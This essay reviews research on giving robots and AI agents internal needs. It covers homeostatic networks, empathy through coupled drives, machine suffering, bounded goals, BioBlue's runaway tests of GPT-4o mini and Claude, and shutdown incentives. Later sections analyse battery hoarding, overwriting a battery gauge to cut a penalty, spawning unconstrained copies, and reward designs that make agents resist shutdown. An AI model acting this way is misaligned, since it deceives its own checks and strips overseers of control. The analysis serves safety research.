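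Real vulnerability may still make the evaluations more accurate. If an engineer sets a temperature limit too high, damage to the motor will reveal the mistake, although the robot may not be able to learn from it. Science News notes that a robot doesn't need to look after its own survival while people keep it charged and connected. The case for self-preservation is therefore strongest where nobody can maintain the robot, as on a space mission, and weaker in a warehouse with mechanics.

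### A network that depends on what it recognises

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested the premise about better behaviour with a small neural network that classified images, such as handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate, which sets how much it changes after each example, and the digits 5 to 9 raised it. After every hundred images, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect. It decided by comparing how accurately two simulated versions of itself, one with the changed rate and one without, classified recent images.

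The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every image of a 0 was labeled "nine". They compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate changed at random, running each 20 times.

The constant network was the most accurate with no swaps, and the homeostatic network was only slightly worse at up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every hundred images, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network raised its learning rate and kept learning. When calm and unstable periods alternated, the homeostatic network raised its rate quickly in the unstable periods but lowered it slowly afterward, which may have hurt its accuracy in the later calm periods.

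The experiment shows that a network benefits from adjusting its learning rate when the labels keep changing, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of vulnerability. A network could test a higher and a lower rate every hundred images and keep whichever worked best, without being vulnerable to the digits. Such a network might adapt just as well, but Man and colleagues did not include one. They also did not compare their method with ADAM, a standard algorithm that adapts the size of a network's updates.

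The published pseudocode raises a further doubt. Man and colleagues explain that misreading a digit can make the network mispredict how the digit will affect it. In the pseudocode, however, the change in learning rate depends on the digit the network predicts, not the true digit. A 3 misread as an 8 would therefore raise the rate, as the network predicted. The program they ran may differ, but in the printed version misreading a digit carries no direct penalty.

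### Does capability require a body at risk?

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025) draw on two ideas from the philosopher Martin Heidegger to make a broader argument. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent is part of its environment, so events can change its sensors, its motors and even its policy. "Being-towards-death" means that the agent must keep working to avoid drifting into states from which it can never recover.

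They argue that an agent in this position does best by keeping its options open. They measure those options by empowerment, roughly the amount of influence an agent has over its future states. In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in a given time. If the warehouse robot can reach 64 places in the next minute, its empowerment is 6 bits. With a flat battery, it can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is zero.

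Keeping options open for a long time requires predicting what will close them. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect this need to predict to push an agent to learn about cause and effect, knowledge that carries over to new situations better than task-specific habits do. They add that an agent can adapt to large changes in the world only if it is open to large changes in itself, and that this openness exposes it to harm.

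Large language models are a counterexample to the claim that capability requires a body that must be maintained. They write software and explain physics without one, and they can direct a robot without having needs of their own. Two systems from 2026, Chen and colleagues' humanoid and DASH, completed most of their tasks on real robots without any drive to preserve the robot.

Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that these were short tasks in familiar settings. They describe current systems as brittle in open-ended environments and lacking any intrinsic motivation to protect others. Jindal and colleagues' tests give some support to the claim of brittleness, since models that could name a likely injury often broke rules about the robot's own body.

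Experience with bodies might well correct that weakness, but experience is different from having something at stake. A model can learn what a robot's gripper can hold from recordings of the robot's movements, even if nothing happens to the model when the gripper breaks. Some failures that look like indifference also have causes other than a lack of concern. Chen and colleagues' robot would have kept approaching the man in black even if it had strongly wished to respect him, because its speech model was too slow.

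An agent can also be open to change without being exposed to every consequence. Man and colleagues' network tested each new learning rate on a simulated version of itself before adopting it. Engineers can also save a copy of a policy and restore it if learning goes wrong. They can't restore a broken leg this way, so the argument is stronger for a robot's hardware than for its software.

The experiments that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite as evidence about capability support a narrower conclusion than theirs. In one line of work, simulated agents that used internal body states to choose between policies outperformed both standard designs and agents that used all their observations to choose, and the advantage grew in more complex environments. This supports giving the body's condition a special role in decisions, which a designer can do with a battery reading, without giving the agent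 a wish to survive.

### From staying alive to caring

Christov-Moore and colleagues derive care from survival, starting from the fact that other agents can open or close off an agent's options. Suppose a warehouse robot can reach 64 places, and a worker can unlock a storeroom with another 64. The worker's help doubles the number of places the robot can reach, which adds one bit of empowerment, so the robot has a reason to keep the worker able to help.

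This gives the robot a reason to look after people who are useful to it, but a frail person in a care home may give it no new options and may reduce the ones it has by needing it to stay at the bedside. The problem is serious for the proposal because eldercare is the first use that Christov-Moore and colleagues mention.

They answer that an embodied agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. It may come to treat others as part of itself if they are predictable and coordinate with it, and then protect their options as its own. But a person with dementia may be unpredictable and hard to coordinate with, and so would be among the first to fall outside that boundary.

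They also expect a mortal agent to become cautious about anything it can't undo. That caution would protect people only when what harms them also harms the robot. A robot that drops a heavy box on a worker's foot may do the worker lasting harm without damaging itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown, though they think an agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

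### What made simulated agents share food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man tested what conditions lead agents with needs to help each other. Their first environment was based on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the Possessor, had food and could eat it or pass it to a second agent, the Partner, which could only wait.

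Each agent's energy was either high or low. At every step, high energy had a 10 percent chance of becoming low, and it then stayed low until the agent ate. An episode ended after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man trained the Possessor with PPO in four conditions, with 20 training runs for each.

| Condition | Can the Possessor observe the Partner's energy? | Whose needs count in its drive? | Result |
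|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Its own | Rarely shared, runs stayed short |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | Its own | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Its own, plus half the Partner's | Shared often, whether or not the Partner needed food |
| Full empathy | Yes | Its own, plus half the Partner's | Shared more selectively, when the Partner was low |

Observation alone achieved nothing because seeing the Partner's hunger gave the Possessor no benefit from sharing. An agent's drive was 3.00 at low energy and 0.05 at high energy, a difference of about 2.94. When a high-energy Possessor shares with a low-energy Partner, it has a 10 percent chance of becoming low itself, which raises its drive by 0.29 on average. Without coupling, it gains nothing in return. With coupling, it gains half of 2.94, or 1.47, which outweighs the expected rise in its own drive. Any coupling weight above 0.1 would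 make sharing worthwhile on that step.

By the same calculation, the Possessor eats before it shares when both agents are low, because eating reduces its drive by 2.94 and sharing reduces it by only 1.47. That order may suit two monkeys, but someone designing a care robot would probably want the robot to put the other agent first.

In the second environment, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a five-space track and carry it to the Partner at the other. Energy fell by 0.003 per step, each meal added 0.1, and the run ended if either agent's energy moved more than one unit from its set point. Agents again failed to help in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions. In the affective condition, the Partner's drive varied widely, probably because the Possessor could not observe the Partner's energy when feeding it.

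The third environment was an open field in which both agents could move, fetch food and pass it to each other. At every step, each agent had a small chance of an accident that cut its energy to −0.7 and left it unable to move. It then had about 300 steps before its energy reached −1 and the run ended. Agents without coupling never learned to help, even when they could observe each other's energy. In one example from the affective condition, an agent fetched food for its immobile partner, which could then move again.

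These agents received each other's energy levels directly from the simulator. Yoshida and Man also tested whether a Possessor could infer the Partner's state from an outward "expression", a set of five numbers determined by the Partner's energy. The Possessor learned a decoder for inferring its own energy from its own expression, then applied that decoder to the Partner's expression.

On the track, pairs survived for an average of 2,625 to 2,812 steps with full empathy, 2,147 with affective empathy and 342 to 356 with cognitive empathy. A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so Possessors in the cognitive condition apparently let their Partners starve.

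Surprisingly, an untrained decoder also helped somewhat when the drives were coupled. Average survival was 1,628 steps with affective empathy and 1,125 to 1,182 with full empathy, though results varied greatly between runs. Yoshida and Man saw no such effect in the first environment, so they suspect it occurred because energy was continuous on the track, but they leave the explanation open.

### Care came from the coupling

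Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these experiments in support of their account. The experiments show that coupled drives can produce help, but they are evidence against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough. Both agents had needs in every condition, but these produced no care until the researchers added the Partner's need to the Possessor's drive.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a similar result, in which a simulated agent maximised the variety of its future states and actions. When the agent's representation included the states of a "pet", it gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move around. The designers had not told it to help, but they had included the pet's movements in what the agent tried to vary, so helping served its objective.

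The *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* experiments are only a partial test of self-interested cooperation. In the open field, an agent had little incentive to keep its partner alive in case it later needed rescuing itself. Each agent had only about a 5 percent chance of an accident in the next hundred steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counted for almost nothing. A more far-sighted agent might learn to help in return for future help. The Partner's starvation also ended the run for the Possessor, but under a reward for reducing drive, an agent at its set point loses nothing when the run ends.

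Yoshida and Man also didn't test a Possessor that had no needs of its own and earned reward only for meeting the Partner's. If it shared just as readily, the helper's vulnerability would have contributed nothing. The decoder experiment suggests that having a need might still teach an agent to recognise the same need in others, but it worked only because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. A robot and a person don't share such a mapping, so a robot that interpreted a tired worker's face by comparison with its own overheated knee joint would probably misread it.

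Man and Damasio's proposal fits these results better than the stronger claim does. They suggest two rules for robots, "feel good" and "feel empathy", and want an obligatory link between a robot's feelings and those of others. Coupling is a simple version of that link, but the designer still has to choose whose needs count, how much weight to give them and how the robot estimates them.

### Could such a machine suffer?

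There is also an ethical objection to building such machines, even if they would work well. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could one day outnumber people, and nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering. He therefore proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Better evidence could shorten or extend the ban.

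Metzinger gives four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer:

- It has conscious experience.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own.
- That model can contain negative states, such as frustrated preferences.
- It can't recognise such a state as only a representation, and so can't distance itself from it.

Blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. A penalty for low battery charge meets none of them by itself, because each concerns conscious experience. But Man and Damasio want machines with equivalents of feeling, and propose using them to study consciousness. In an interview in Science News' *'Feeling & Knowing' explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio said that a computer able to regulate itself and sense deviations would be on the way to having feelings. The objection about suffering is therefore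 stronger if supporters are right about what they would be building.

Metzinger also warns that suffering could become commercially attractive, because it might speed up learning by giving a system a motive it can't remove. In Metoyer's experiment, agents that could reset their needs without penalty almost never learned the task, which gives designers a practical reason to want such a motive. But Metzinger doubts that intelligence requires a fear of death. He thinks rational artificial agents could lack the human bias towards continuing to exist, whereas Man and Damasio want self-preservation to be an intelligent agent's overarching goal.

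In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which is a reason to worry less about ordinary robots. He emphasises that living cells continually rebuild the materials they are made of. A robot could have real homeostasis, he writes, because it has to maintain its energy and structure, but it would not produce itself in this way. Simulating the process wouldn't be enough either, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

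On this view, the warehouse robot's battery management is harmless, but a soft body that repairs itself is a step towards a system that might be conscious. Seth accepts that he may be wrong altogether. He warns that if conscious machines did appear, they could suffer in large numbers and in ways people might not recognise. His January 2026 essay on the subject calls even conscious-seeming AI a bad idea, according to Noema's *Anil Seth*. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, the fact that a machine isn't alive would be weaker evidence that it can't suffer.

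*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) contends that Metzinger's argument for a ban rests on a category error. A more practical reply is that regulation can be purely functional, as in a thermostat, which corrects temperature deviations without anyone supposing that it feels cold.

Metzinger allows that a machine might represent frustrated preferences without suffering. He quotes Agarwal and Edelman's suggestion that a system could keep a self-model and avoid negative states while remaining aware that they are only representations, though this would take more computation. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) doubts that a system could keep the regulatory function of pain without the suffering.

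The functional reply also creates a dilemma for the original proposal. If ordinary numbers can provide the benefits of regulation, designers have no practical reason to aim for feelings, but if the benefits require real feelings, they come with the moral risk. So far, the experimental gains have come from quantities such as a learning rate and a simulated energy level, and none of the experiments tested whether feeling anything would increase those gains.

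## Whether bounded targets prevent runaway behaviour

A robot that earns a point for every box can always gain by getting another, unlike a hungry animal, which eventually has enough food. AI safety researchers have long worried about goals without an upper limit, and their standard example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, is the main advocate of instead giving agents goals that specify how much is enough. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues that excess harms the objective the agent was pursuing, so an agent should lose reward for having too much as well as too little.

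His case for the safety of such agents has four parts:

1. The agent must meet several needs together. Extra food doesn't make up for a lack of water.
2. The agent can rest. Once every quantity is in range, no further action improves its score.
3. Extreme action gains little, because the agent can only remove the deviations it already has.
4. Interruption costs little, because an agent whose needs are met has little left to lose by stopping.

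A simple version of the score is a penalty equal to the sum of the squared deviations from the targets. Like the drive in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, it makes the agent address its largest deficit first and stop when it has enough.

Bounded targets discourage extreme action only when the agent is near the target. The best possible score is zero, but the penalty grows without limit as the agent gets further from the target. With a squared penalty, an agent 40 units short of food can gain 1,600 points by ending the shortage by any means, which may be enough incentive to do something drastic. Pihlakas acknowledges the related risk that somebody could push a quantity far out of range to provoke the agent into doing harm.

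### From 99 percent to 99.99 percent

A more serious objection is that even when every need is satisfied and the reward has stopped rising, the agent can always increase its probability of staying at the set point.

Suppose the warehouse robot receives a reward of 1 if its charge stays in range through the next shift and 0 otherwise. It can swap batteries, and each battery has an independent one in ten chance of failing. The charge leaves the range only if every battery within reach fails.

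| Batteries within reach | Chance of staying in range | Expected reward added by the last battery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

Each battery adds a tenth as much as the one before, but always adds something. If taking batteries has no downside for the robot and it has no other objective, it does best by collecting every battery in the building, including those that other robots need. Real batteries can also fail together, for example in a power cut. After a few spares, most of the remaining risk would come from these shared failures, and the robot would gain more by guarding the charger than by collecting another battery.

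The bound is still useful despite this objection. Once the robot has two batteries, it can gain only another 0.01 from becoming perfectly certain, so even a weak competing objective would stop the hoarding. A robot that earned a point for every battery would gain as much from the hundredth as from the third. But the bound only stops the hoarding if the robot has a competing objective, and a target for its own charge doesn't provide one.

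### Three repairs

The designers could penalise the robot for its actions. With a penalty of 0.002 per battery, the third is worth taking and the fourth isn't. But the penalty must reflect the harm, and it would still be 0.002 if the third battery belonged to a robot that was about to carry medicine.

Actions that take little effort can also have large effects. In an online exchange, a critic asked Pihlakas to consider an AI whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and for which every thought and action is slightly unpleasant. The AI would avoid the effort of building a fortress around the bin, but it could rent a server and run a copy of its code without that aversion, and the copy would build the fortress.

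Pihlakas accepted that this could happen. He replied that homeostasis is one of several properties a safe agent needs and was never meant to be sufficient. He disputed that the copy would be free, since the original agent would be responsible for whatever the copy did. He also said that a powerful agent shouldn't have a single objective. A proper copy, he said, would consider the original's other needs and recognise diminishing returns from a thicker wall.

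The reply about responsibility works only if damage done by the copy counts against the original agent's score. Legal liability would fall on people, and the agent might give it no weight. The reply about a proper copy assumes that the agent has a reason to make one, which is what the critic doubted. Pihlakas plans to test this in a simulated world where an agent can create well-behaved or runaway helpers and has to learn to create only the well-behaved ones.

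A time limit on the goal reduces how much the robot gains from making success more certain. If the robot has a 1 percent chance of leaving its range on any day, its chance of lasting 100 days without a failure is about 37 percent. Hoarding batteries could raise that chance by up to 63 percentage points, compared with one point if the goal covers a single day. Pihlakas made a similar point about the paperclips, that a request for 100 of them doesn't mean the bin must contain 100 forever, because somebody presumably wants to take them away. But with a one-day limit the robot still gains something from hoarding, and it has no reason to avoid damage that appears the day after.

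The designers could also tell the robot to accept any plan with at least a 99 percent chance of success. Two batteries would then be enough, but the robot could still choose twenty unless it were also told to pick the qualifying plan that uses the fewest resources or causes the least disruption. If the robot wrongly believed that half of all batteries fail, it would conclude that it needed seven to reach 99 percent. An agent could also satisfy the rule by building a copy of itself that never stops working.

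Pihlakas prefers to prevent runaway behaviour by giving the agent many competing objectives, which protects whatever the designers include among them. If the warehouse robot's targets include the other robots' charge, taking their batteries moves it further from its targets overall. Similarly, Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents helped each other only after the researchers had added the partner's hunger to the agent's drive.

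### Altering the sensor

The robot can also lower its penalty by changing the gauge reading instead of charging the battery. Suppose the target charge is 60 percent, the gauge correctly reads 15 percent, and the penalty is the square of the difference, 45² or 2,025. If the robot can overwrite the gauge so that it always shows 60, the penalty falls to zero and stays there while the battery runs down.

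A set point doesn't discourage a robot from freezing its own battery gauge, because a frozen gauge holds the reading at its target more steadily than charging can. Adding more needs doesn't help if the robot can overwrite their sensors as well. A limit on acceptable risk doesn't help either, because a frozen gauge is almost certain to meet it.

Penalizing a robot for tampering with its battery gauge can work, as it did with the reset action in Metoyer's simulation. But a designer can penalize only the methods of tampering that she has thought of. It is safer to keep the gauge's software beyond the robot's control and compare the gauge's reading with an independent measurement, such as how far the robot has walked since its last charge.

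### What BioBlue tested

All of this concerns agents that pursue their stated targets competently. A language model given the same targets might not pursue them at all. In *BioBlue* (2025, revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four kinds of task, running each model ten times for 100 steps on each kind.

At every step, the model received a short text with the current levels and the rewards for its last action, and replied with one or two whole numbers. It had no map to navigate and no sensor to alter.

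| Task | What the model had to do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| One need | Keep a level near 100 despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two needs | Keep two independent levels near 100 | Both pushed one level far past its target |
| Sustainability | Harvest potatoes that regrow more slowly when few remain | GPT-4o mini harvested too little, Claude too much |
| Balancing | Divide up to ten units a step between two goods, each worth less the more the model has | Both often put everything into one good |

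In the homeostasis tasks, the model could raise a level by consuming something but couldn't lower it. If a level was too high, the model had to reply with zero and wait for random changes to bring the level down. A small deviation from the target carried no penalty.

In the sustainability task, Claude harvested too many potatoes, which slowed their regrowth, but it never used them up. GPT-4o mini let the potatoes reach their maximum and then fell into a pointless cycle of harvesting two, three and four in turn.

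In a second version of the balancing task, the instructions also stated that balancing the totals is beneficial. Performance was much better, but some runs still ended with all the harvest going to one good.

*BioBlue* gives no failure rate for any task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose print excerpts from failed runs, but readers must work out totals from the logs. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an online account of the same research, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages hide the failures, which begin at different steps and affect different objectives. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but a count of failed runs would avoid both problems. The excerpts show runaway consumption in at least three of GPT-4o mini's ten runs with two needs. Some runs succeeded to the end, and anyone deciding whether to trust such a model would want to know how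 many.

### Three runs that went wrong

In one two-need run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within about ten units of their targets for most of the first 41 steps printed in the paper. It then began consuming the second resource when that level was already above target, and finished 227 units over.

In another, much more extreme run, the model's requests for the second resource rose by five at a time from step 31, starting at 15 and reaching 325 by step 99. The level ended 10,978 units above a target of 100.

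The third example is Claude on the balancing task without the hint. It divided its harvest fairly evenly for five steps, then moved towards the first good, and put all ten units into it from step 11 to step 100. The final totals were 1,076 and 154.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose emphasise that failures often follow a period of success, well before the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is full. They infer that the models understand the task and drift away from it later, so a short test could miss the problem. The length of the successful period varies a lot. In one balancing run with the hint, GPT-4o mini chose an even split only once before it started to drift. Pihlakas and colleagues add that models usually don't recover after such a change. GPT-4o mini partially recovered in one run where the second level was 48 units too high. It mostly waited while the level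 fell to 31, then started consuming again.

Every homeostasis run with runaway behaviour in the excerpts comes from GPT-4o mini, although the paper attributes the failure to both models. The Claude excerpt shows a milder problem. The model replied only with zeros and sevens, and one level hovered up to 15 units too high.

### Maximising or repeating?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose observed these sequences and interpret them as a sign that language models, though they look balanced on the surface, lean towards maximising one thing without limit. They suggest that a model may treat more reward as always better by default, or that its training added objectives together in a way that made neglecting one of them acceptable. But the revised paper presents the results as evidence about behaviour, not about the mechanism behind it.

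The most extreme run is weaker evidence of maximising than its final total suggests. Supplies were unlimited, so a model maximising consumption could have requested a million units at once. Its requests instead rose steadily by five, which looks more like continuing a number sequence. Similarly, in the balancing run with the hint, GPT-4o mini's share for the first good went 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and stayed at zero.

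The model also didn't neglect the other need in that extreme run. In the printed steps after step 7 where the first resource's previous level is known, the model consumed the first resource if that level was below target and the second if it wasn't. At step 99, the first level was 6 units too low and the second almost 11,000 too high, and the model correctly consumed 6 units of the first resource and none of the second. It still responded accurately to the first level, but had apparently stopped treating "consume nothing" as an option. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that models may have trouble waiting when they have two needs, though they could wait when they had one.

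The reward may also explain why the models kept consuming. The homeostasis tasks penalised deviation from the target but also awarded a point for every unit consumed, so a model that followed the reward and overlooked the penalty would keep consuming. That would still be a serious mistake, but it would be weaker evidence of a general preference for maximising. Running the task without the consumption reward would help to distinguish between these explanations.

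Repetition is the alternative explanation with the most support. Pihlakas and Kuriakose listed it among their hypotheses, and the abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours it, suggesting that the model increasingly bases its actions on its own recent actions instead of the instructions. The abstract does not explain why this happens only with several objectives.

Some independent evidence suggests that repetition harms language models that control agents. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counted action loops, meaning sequences of at least three actions that recurred within a trial. Looping was negatively correlated with success (−0.69). Adding errors to the model's observations reduced looping, by about 26 percent on average when 40 percent of the observed states were wrong, and sometimes improved success. The correlation alone can't show that loops cause failure, because a model that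 is stuck for another reason may also repeat itself.

An agent can fail on a long run without showing any sign of maximising. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulation in which language models run a vending machine business. Every model had some runs collapse, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. The collapses didn't coincide with a full context window.

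A simple test of the repetition hypothesis would be to rerun *BioBlue* while showing the model only the current levels. These contain everything it needs to choose well, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the message history wasn't strictly necessary. If the runaway runs disappeared, copying would be the likely cause, but if they remained, the case for a tendency to maximise would be stronger.

Both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so *BioBlue*'s results don't establish how a current model would behave. They also don't cover models trained to reason at length before answering. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that such models might be more prone to drift because they process the same problem repeatedly.

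The cause of the runaways matters less for a warehouse robot than for theory, because a simple rule outside the model would have stopped all the published homeostasis runaways, whether they came from maximising or from copying. The rule would reject any request to raise a level that is already above its target.

### The gridworld benchmarks

Pihlakas's companion benchmarks add movement. An agent walks around a five-by-five grid that may contain food, water, coins, dangerous squares or another agent. It receives readings of its own food and water levels and loses points if either is too low or too high.

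He tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three kinds of neural network. He ran training for about a million steps and repeated it 100 times. He ran GPT-4o mini only once per benchmark because of the cost. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules. The scores below come from layouts that changed between episodes.

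| Environment | Random | Trained agents | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, no upper limit | 0.85 | 0.50 to 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, with a healthy range | −90.75 | −92.35 to −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, each with a range | −181.76 | −184.61 to −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold to collect | −177.25 | −183.50 to −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
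| Food that regrows | 9.04 | 0.20 to 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| One food square for two agents | −87.45 | −90.08 to −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini collected food almost perfectly when more was always better, but did no better than random movement when they had to keep food within a healthy range. Training and testing on the same layout helped only a little. The best of the trained agents still scored −72.91 with only one need to regulate, so unfamiliar maps explain just a small part of the failure.

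Some of the agents may have starved rather than eaten too much. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two, and two versions of A2C had the same pair of scores on the fixed layout. An agent can't stand on food and water at the same time, so the exact doubling suggests that these agents took in neither. Pihlakas reports only total scores here, which don't distinguish starvation from excess.

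Laurencon and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents that learned to hold two resources near their set points. Pihlakas's results apply to common algorithms with their usual settings and limited training, so they don't show that reinforcement learning in general can't handle bounded goals.

The task with regrowing food shows how a benchmark can mislead. Random movement scored highest because the food had time to spread across the map before the agent found it. The hand-written rules scored only 0.64 because none of them covered letting food regrow. They did well on the homeostasis tasks because they specified when to stop eating.

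Average scores can also hide rare failures. In some of the DQN experiments, Pihlakas saw agents do well in 95 percent of trials and fail badly in the other 5 percent. A manager who tested a robot with that failure rate ten times would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no failures.

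## Internal drives, self-preservation and shutdown

Pihlakas expects agents with bounded needs to be easy to interrupt. Whether they are depends on the reward they get for being switched off, which designers often leave at zero without considering it.

### What being off is worth

Suppose the warehouse robot has a low battery and a drive of 10. If it keeps running, it can charge and bring the drive down to 6, then 3, then 0, where it stays. The discount factor is 0.9, and being off scores 0.

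If the reward is the fall in drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, continuing is worth

4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 = 9.13

The robot therefore has a reason to resist being switched off before it has charged. That reason disappears once the drive reaches 0, because the drive can't fall any further and later relief only makes up for an earlier rise. If the drive rises to 2 and the robot corrects it one step later, the total reward is −2 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.2, so a satisfied robot may even do slightly better if it is off.

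Now suppose the reward is minus the drive that remains after each step. Continuing is worth

−(6 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 0) = −8.7

and the same hungry robot does better by being off.

Keramati and Gutkin's proof implies that both rewards favour the same behaviour while the robot is running (9.13 = 10 − 0.1 × 8.7). But the proof doesn't cover a robot that someone switches off at a drive of 10, because that robot never reaches the set point.

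The two rewards give the robot different incentives about shutdown because a score of 0 means something different under each. When the reward is the fall in drive, 0 means that the drive has stopped changing, as if the robot stayed hungry forever, whereas when the reward is minus the remaining drive, 0 means that the need has vanished. If the designers kept penalising the switched-off robot for a drive frozen at 10, being off would score −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100, and the robot would have a reason to resist shutdown under the second reward too.

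| Reward | Hungry robot: continue | Hungry robot: off | Satisfied robot: continue | Satisfied robot: off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in drive | 9.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus remaining drive | −8.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus remaining drive, which freezes at shutdown | −8.7 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in drive, plus 1 for every step the robot is on | 19.13 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fall in drive, with a penalty of 20 for shutdown | 9.13 | −20 | 0 | −20 |

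In the last two rows, even the satisfied robot has a reason to resist shutdown. A survival bonus or a penalty for "death" creates that reason in every state, provided it outweighs whatever the robot expects to lose by continuing to run.

A reward based only on the fall in drive has one advantage here, because its total can't exceed the present drive. If the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.99, continuing is worth 9.91 to the hungry robot, still less than 10, while the value of the survival bonus rises from 10 to 100.

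A bounded goal doesn't guarantee this advantage. The robot that hoarded spare batteries earned a reward of 1 for each shift in which its charge stayed in range. Because the reward is positive when the charge is in range, it works like a survival bonus over repeated shifts.

### Scores that nobody chose

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as receiving no further observations and taking no further actions. For an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. Such an agent avoids certain death when all rewards are non-negative and it has an alternative worth more than 0, but seeks death when all rewards are negative.

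This is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally lowers every option's score equally, so the best option stays the best. Death is the exception because its score stays at 0.

No computer could run the agents in the proof, but ordinary trained agents show the same effect. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) examines a method in which an agent learns to copy an expert and a second network scores the resemblance. Agents kept going without completing the task when the scores were always positive, and tended to end the episode when the scores were always negative. In simpler environments, the negative scores taught agents to complete the task without any expert examples, because completing it stopped the penalties.

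Designers also have a good reason to add a survival bonus when a robot is learning to walk. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for each step that a simulated walker stayed upright. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the walker struggled to discover a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward.

This bonus is meant to discourage falling. But if an operator's stop ends the bonus just as a fall does, the training gives the robot equal reason to avoid both.

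### Scoring an authorised stop

The designers should therefore score a fall, an empty battery and an authorised stop separately. The robot should lose reward for falling and for running out of charge. For an authorised stop, it could receive the reward it expected from continuing, which is 9.13 when it is hungry and 0 when it is satisfied. It would then gain nothing by resisting in either state.

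*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes a related method in imitation learning, an algorithm that learns a reward for the state after an episode ends instead of leaving that reward at 0. This removes the bias towards or away from ending the episode.

Such compensation depends on how accurately the robot estimates the value of continuing. If the robot receives 9.5 for stopping when continuing is actually worth 9.13, it gains 0.37 by getting somebody to press the button. A robot that is exactly indifferent to being stopped also has no reason to keep the button working, so people still have to maintain it.

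Making the robot prefer to be off would be a poor alternative. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a death-seeking agent could act as a tripwire, because it would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it became dangerously intelligent. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. An 80 kg humanoid, for example, might fall over if that were the quickest way to switch off.

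Martin and colleagues also show that an agent can wrongly learn that its surroundings are safe. If it learns by updating probabilities, each risk it survives makes it more confident of this, because it can never observe its own death. Even a robot with a strong incentive to survive might therefore become careless.

These scores matter only if the robot can predict a shutdown and influence it. A button that makes the robot kneel without going through the planner is useful whatever the reward is.

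### Self-preservation without a drive

An agent without internal needs can still have a reason to stay on. Suppose the designers remove the warehouse robot's battery drive and give it 1 point per box. With twenty boxes left, one box per step and a discount factor of 0.9, continuing is worth 8.8 points, almost as much as it was with the battery drive. Being off earns nothing, so the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown and to keep its battery charged.

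*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) summarises Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that rational agents converge on self-preservation because it makes them more likely to fulfil their goals later. It adds that Turner and colleagues (2021) supported the idea mathematically by showing that optimal policies tend to keep options open. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* is sceptical of the argument's conclusion, but explains that the argument assumes no malice or emotion, "just a thin layer of means–end reasoning".

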